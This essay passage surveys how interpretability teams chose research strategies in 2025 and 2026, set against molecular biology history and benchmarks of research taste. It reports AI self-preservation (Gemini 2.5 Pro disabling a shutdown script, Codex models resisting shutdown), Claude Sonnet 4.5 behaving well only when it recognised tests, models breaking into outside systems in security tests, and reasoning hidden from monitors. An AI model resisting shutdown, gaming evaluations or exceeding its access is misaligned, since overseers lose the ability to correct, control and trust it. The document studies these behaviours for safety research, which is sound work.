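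These disputes are hard to settle partly because, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that scores an explanation on how faithful it is to the model and how complex it is. Researchers could use such scores to address the argument about size by measuring, for each behaviour, how short an explanation can get before it stops predicting what the model does, including in rare cases. Closing brackets might take a few lines to explain, and deception far more.

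Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption behind all this work the principle of explanatory optimism. In its weak form, it holds that people can understand most of what is important in the behaviour of systems like these. It would be false if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no person could grasp even with good explanations and tools. They offer no argument that the principle is true, and they think interpretability researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it. Molecular biologists had no such guarantee in 1940 either, and Delbrück hoped ordinary physics would fail to explain heredity.

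## How interpretability groups choose problems in 2025 and 2026

Interpretability groups choose problems without knowing whether people can understand most of what a large network does. Between December 2025 and December 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly explained their choices. Much of their disagreement is about how long they can wait for a useful result.

### DeepMind's change of strategy

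In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that DeepMind's team had stopped aiming at complete reverse engineering because the useful results so far had come from partial understanding, and a full account of any large model still looked remote. They suspect that a network contains some clear structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but very little on the rest. The team also thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, may arrive fairly soon, and the team wants to be useful before then.

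The team now starts a focused project from a problem that matters for making AGI safe, which it calls its North Star. The systems it worries about most don't exist yet, so it picks a proxy task on a current model.

The researchers then try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems in a computer terminal, where a message warned that the machine would shut down before the work was finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they added that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. This explanation may not cover every model, because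 the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models still occasionally resisted.

In projects driven by curiosity, researchers pick a setting where useful findings seem likely and explore it freely for a period fixed in advance, often about two weeks. They then have to show that their findings let them do or predict something, though they can choose the task after exploring. If they can't find a suitable task, they may extend the period once. The team advises them to discuss an extension with someone outside the project.

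### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed perfectly behaved

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, opened a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with a case from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it took the most ethical action to pass them.

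Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction in the model's activations that represented "this is a test". Researchers usually find such a direction by taking the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. They can then weaken the idea while the model is running by changing its activations *h* to

h − αv

where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength of the change. With this adjustment, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

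The obvious alternative to steering was to write more realistic tests, but developers write most of their tests with language models, and Sonnet 4.5 could recognise model-written text. Nanda and colleagues could not think of another method they expected to work better than steering. Steering also did not require anyone to trace a circuit or explain how the model recognises a test.

The test scenarios were contrived, so the 8% does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The direction *v* might also have included some idea of good behaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused misbehaviour that the model would never have shown otherwise. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but they say researchers must check for it. Subtracting random directions of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but not whether *v* includes an idea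 of good behaviour. To test that, researchers would also need to subtract *v* in situations where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

### Newton, Darwin and the two-week limit

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected in the discussion that followed the announcement. Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will matter. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what mechanics would do for the world, especially before working it out. Ngo thinks that constantly asking about impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from the open-ended curiosity that often leads to such discoveries. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety research had settled for small improvements, but said this complaint was mainly about work less relevant than DeepMind's.

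Nanda and colleagues expected an objection like this. They accept that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries, and that part of the field should do it. But they think it attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably favor directed research. In their view, persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great. They describe the two-week limit as a way to make people decide whether to continue, instead of continuing by default.

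Their reply depends on how many researchers already follow their own curiosity, which they admit is hard to judge. If most of the field took their advice, Ngo would start to have the better argument.

Another participant pointed out that curiosity had also driven most of the progress in AI that now worries people. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that deep learning took over when the field put that goal aside to improve scores that were easier to measure. Ngo conceded that it is easy to make history fit a theory after the event.

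### The ambitious case

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the goal that DeepMind's team gave up. Gao led the research on weight-sparse models at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. One reason Gao gives is that some hypotheses are hard to distinguish by behaviour alone, such as whether a model is obedient or only pretending to be. Gao compares testing behaviour to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the whole state of the program, often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

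The other reason is that AGI will probably differ a great deal from current models. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working than researchers who found it by trial and error.

Gao also argues that ambitious research does have a measure of progress. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by using it to simulate the feature's activations, as Goodfire's researchers did with neurons. For circuits, they can use a strict test called causal scrubbing. It replaces activations throughout the model with activations from other inputs, wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the model gets worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Every existing interpretability method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions and make them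 harder as the methods improve.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits that perform tasks of roughly similar complexity. The circuit found in 2022 that makes GPT-2 Small complete a sentence with "Mary" has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Circuits in the weight-sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is awkward, since OpenAI trained the newer models to be readable. The next target would be a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

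One reader replied that no person could hold in mind all the detail that a model absorbs from the world. Researchers who want only correct answers to particular questions still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns each answer, and backup components like those in GPT-2 Small make this hard in practice. The reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable. A mathematician asked whether networks might have a good explanation for each kind of input but none that covers them all.

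Another reader made an argument for Gao's side that is hard to answer under DeepMind's approach. Many practical safety methods find a warning sign inside a model and then train or select models that don't show it. This also favours models that misbehave without showing the sign. Researchers who understand the cause of the misbehaviour could remove that cause instead. The same reader thought a line of research should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, including a lot of work by AI.

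DeepMind's team and Gao both want measurements that can show a researcher is wrong, but they differ over what to measure. A perfect score on causal scrubbing would mean that an explanation accounts for the behaviour, whereas nobody knows what a 10% lower reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder means. But DeepMind's team could still question the value of a partial score on Gao's tests, and Gao doesn't say how high an explanation has to score before it helps make any model safer.

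Some findings about how models work can also be tested on practical tasks. Goodfire's researchers argue that neurons are readable by themselves, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using neurons for safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

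### Anthropic moves towards the present

Anthropic's interpretability team long had the most ambitious programme of the three. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the team's work on superposition as a foundation for what might follow. A setback from that period shows how hard it is to pick a good starting problem. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn and colleagues report that they first tried their methods on tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, expecting these to be easier than language models. They found features that matched particular ways of drawing a digit, but no clear sign that the networks used these features as components. The problem was harder than they had expected, and they moved on to language models. They wondered whether some networks are too small to form clear concepts.

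Lindsey's team already worked differently from DeepMind's. Nanda and colleagues write that Lindsey starts with an interesting question, such as what a model's "assistant" personality consists of, and tries whatever tools are available until an answer emerges. Lindsey finds a practical task useful as a final check but not much help before then, and is wary of focusing on one too early. Nanda and colleagues consider the team unusually successful at this, but don't expect most researchers to be able to relax the time limits in the same way.

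In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's wider interpretability team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, but Lindsey also cited changes in the models.

Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out, but this may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have more need to read a model's activations when it does more of its reasoning without writing it out.

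Claude models also damaged trust when they broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026, and Anthropic had to find out why. Such investigations often depend on how the model interpreted its situation when it acted, which its outputs may not reveal. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

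Goodfire's *intentional design* presents interpretability as a way to steer what a model learns during training, which developers can currently do only crudely. Steering training requires more understanding than monitoring a model does, because a developer has to know what a change in training will produce.

### Translating activations into text

Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable than explaining its mechanisms in full. One tool of this kind is the natural language autoencoder, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study:

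- The verbaliser receives one set of activations and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activations.

Researchers train the two together and reward them when the recovered activations are close to the originals. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of English replacing the list of features. A description that omits something important should make the activations harder to recover.

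This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The verbaliser could use odd phrases as a private code that the reconstructor can decode but a person would misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still read like plausible interpretations and became more informative during training. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation.

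Better evidence comes from using the tool on tasks. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so, and they confirmed these cases with other methods. In a separate exercise, AI agents had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

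A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, picks out single words for the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it by clustering activations and discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. The new version shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

Anthropic now runs monitors based on translation tools while its models are in use, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A translation does not describe a mechanism by Machamer, Darden and Craver's standard, because it describes one state of the model and not how the model got there. It is more like the radioactive label in Zamecnik's experiments, which showed where the amino acids were, though the biochemists still had to work out how they had arrived.

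### From the double helix to insulin

Molecular biology took much longer than 18 months to become useful. Watson and Crick proposed the double helix in 1953, and biologists completed the table of codons in 1966. In 1973 they developed recombinant DNA, a technique for joining DNA from different organisms and copying it in bacteria. Human insulin made by engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982, 29 years after the double helix. A funder who required a medical use within ten years would have rejected nearly all the research in the five episodes.

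Recombinant DNA is also a good example for Ngo. It depends on enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences. Biologists found these enzymes by investigating why phages grown in one strain of bacteria often did badly in another, which Luria and others had noticed in the early 1950s. The second strain was cutting up the phages' DNA. Nobody in 1952 could have given genetic engineering as the reason for studying this.

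But the biologists got evidence much sooner than their work had practical uses. Brenner, Jacob and Meselson began their experiment on heavy ribosomes about two months after they thought of it. Nirenberg identified the first codon about two years after choosing the problem. Zamecnik's group took a decade to work out the steps before the ribosome, but got new results from its assay throughout. A rule requiring some results within a few months would have stopped few of these projects, and it might have kept Delbrück from spending most of his later career studying a fungus.

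The history is therefore a weaker argument against DeepMind's two-week limit for showing signs of progress than against a demand for work that is useful within 18 months. Two weeks is still very short. Hoagland, Zamecnik and their colleagues needed two years to show that the leucine on their RNA was not an artefact, although they had a surprising result to justify carrying on.

The biologists, however, had no deadline. People with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle, and an engineered version would be useful whenever it arrived. An explanation of how models deceive people would be much less useful if it came after a dangerous model was already in use. Even if slower research would eventually discover more, someone who expects such models within three years has good reason to favour Anthropic's new priorities, and much more reason than someone who expects them in 20 years.

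### Which strategy each episode supports

None of the groups bases its strategy on these episodes, so the matches in this table are inferences.

| Episode | What it supports | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Phages and *E. coli* | Gao's plan to master small, shared systems first | Delbrück's fungus was a small system too |
| Code by theory | Testing ideas early, as all three groups recommend | Brenner's best result needed no new experiment |
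| Transfer RNA | Lindsey's open exploration with a strict test at the end | The group already had a reliable assay |
| Messenger RNA | Stopping to question what everyone assumes | No task or time limit would have prompted this |
| Reading the code | DeepMind's focused projects and simple methods | The target was a scientific question, not a practical one |

The discovery of messenger RNA fits the current strategies least well. The laboratories involved were producing good results on well-chosen tasks, but a mistaken belief about ribosomes survived because it was built into their descriptions of those tasks. The belief was corrected only when people who knew different facts talked to each other. DeepMind's team advises researchers to ask every few days what the big idea is, which might help, but people usually answer that question in terms they already accept.

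The episodes can't show how many people should follow each strategy. Biochemists and molecular biologists followed different strategies, and both were necessary, but nobody can test how the 1950s would have gone with a different ratio of the two. The episodes also don't show what happens when researchers are under pressure to produce something useful, since even Zamecnik's group was free to drift away from cancer research.

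### How people say they learned to choose

All these strategies depend on research taste, the ability to judge, before seeing results, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. DeepMind's team says exploratory projects need more of it than focused ones. If someone's explorations keep failing, the team advises doing focused work for a while, because the skills they build there will make later explorations more productive.

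Crick's memoir, *What Mad Pursuit* (1988), describes a "gossip test". After the war, Crick noticed that he kept telling friends about recent discoveries in antibiotics, a subject he knew little about, and concluded that people are really interested in whatever they gossip about. The test helped him choose a field, but he could not have used it to determine that the adaptor was a better idea than the comma-free code, since he talked about both.

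Olah recommends that researchers list some ideas, ask a mentor to score each from 1 to 10, and discuss the scores that seem wrong. Nanda compares acquiring research taste to training a neural network, because a researcher makes a choice, sees how it turns out and adjusts. One project may take months, so the lessons come slowly. Nanda suggests predicting what a mentor will say before asking, which provides many more lessons in the same time.

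This advice comes from people who succeeded, and nobody has compared researchers who followed it with similar researchers who didn't. People who learn from a mentor also pick up the mentor's mistakes. In response to DeepMind's announcement, Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, blamed the field's earlier choices partly on "genius worship" of Olah. If Hendrycks is right, Olah's and Nanda's exercises could make the problem worse, because they teach people to agree with someone else.

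### Measuring taste

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure whether AI models have this kind of judgement. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 questions based on real research proposals and had it write 135 new proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal and scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

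Baig and colleagues then checked how often two researchers who had not talked to each other preferred the same proposal. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judgements included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

When Baig and colleagues did not filter for confidence, experienced researchers agreed no more often than expected by chance. Discussion increased agreement only when the researchers were also confident in their views. To get a usable test, the team kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

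The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, and the lowest score was about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so only Fable 5 beat chance, and it did so barely. It scored 48% with little reasoning effort and 60% with the most.

The models made some of their errors by overrating proposals that closely answered the question, although both they and the researchers had been instructed not to judge on this basis. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Showing the models examples of earlier judgements helped some, but often by teaching them shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

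Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A score far enough below chance would suggest that a model's answers consistently differed from the researchers' rather than being random guesses, because reversing the answers would give a score above chance.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* was unfair to both the researchers and the models. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal, and the models could not search the literature. With more time, the researchers might agree more with each other and the models' scores might rise.

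A deeper problem is that the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Watson disliked Crick's adaptors and Ames called Nirenberg's plan suicidal, while many admired the comma-free code, which was wrong. A model would probably have lost points on a version of TASTE built in 1957 for favouring the ideas that turned out to be right. Baig and colleagues present their measure as a proxy for one part of research judgement. It is useful for that, because a model that could predict experts' comments would save experts time.

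*TastyBench* uses a different proxy for taste, how quickly a paper collects citations. Frontier models were bad at predicting this too, but the researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of taste. In a discussion of *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one participant described testing models on a narrower skill, proposing the follow-up experiments that a paper's main claim needs. This task has clearer right answers, but it covers only the part of taste needed after someone has chosen the question.

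### When experiments are cheap

AI models are already good at research where a measurement can replace judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

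An agent that can measure a fault can try many remedies instead of choosing the best one in advance. Biologists did the same when they could list the options. Once Nirenberg's group had a fast binding assay, it could test all 64 triplets rather than guess which were interesting. Cammarata proposes a similar approach for neural networks, in which agents run experiments on neurons and circuits in bulk. But nobody could have listed the possible explanations for why ribosomal RNA has the same composition in every bacterium, because the right one required a molecule nobody had thought of.

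Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of experiments and two years of deciding what to do next. If agents make the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 years, and deciding takes up 71% of the time instead of 20%. Speeding up the experiments further would save less than ten months, so only better or faster judgement would make much difference.

Making experiments easier to run also produces more false discoveries. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are right. If the test passes every right idea and 5% of the wrong ones, about 50 wrong ideas will pass, and only one in six of the ideas that pass will be right. A researcher with good taste who ran the same test on 20 ideas, of which 5 were right, would pass about one wrong idea for every seven right ones. The agents can easily repeat the test, and if the errors are independent, a second round leaves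 only two or three wrong ideas. Repetition won't help if the test itself is flawed, as when an SAE gives good explanations of a random network, so someone has to notice the flaw.

Inexpensive experiments could also improve the study of research taste. Researchers could have agents carry out both proposals in each TASTE pair, then ask experts which result taught them more, without showing them the earlier scores. Experts would still disagree, but judging a finished experiment is easier than judging a plan. Their answers would show who was right when GPT-6.2 Astra disagreed with researchers who were confident in their preferences.
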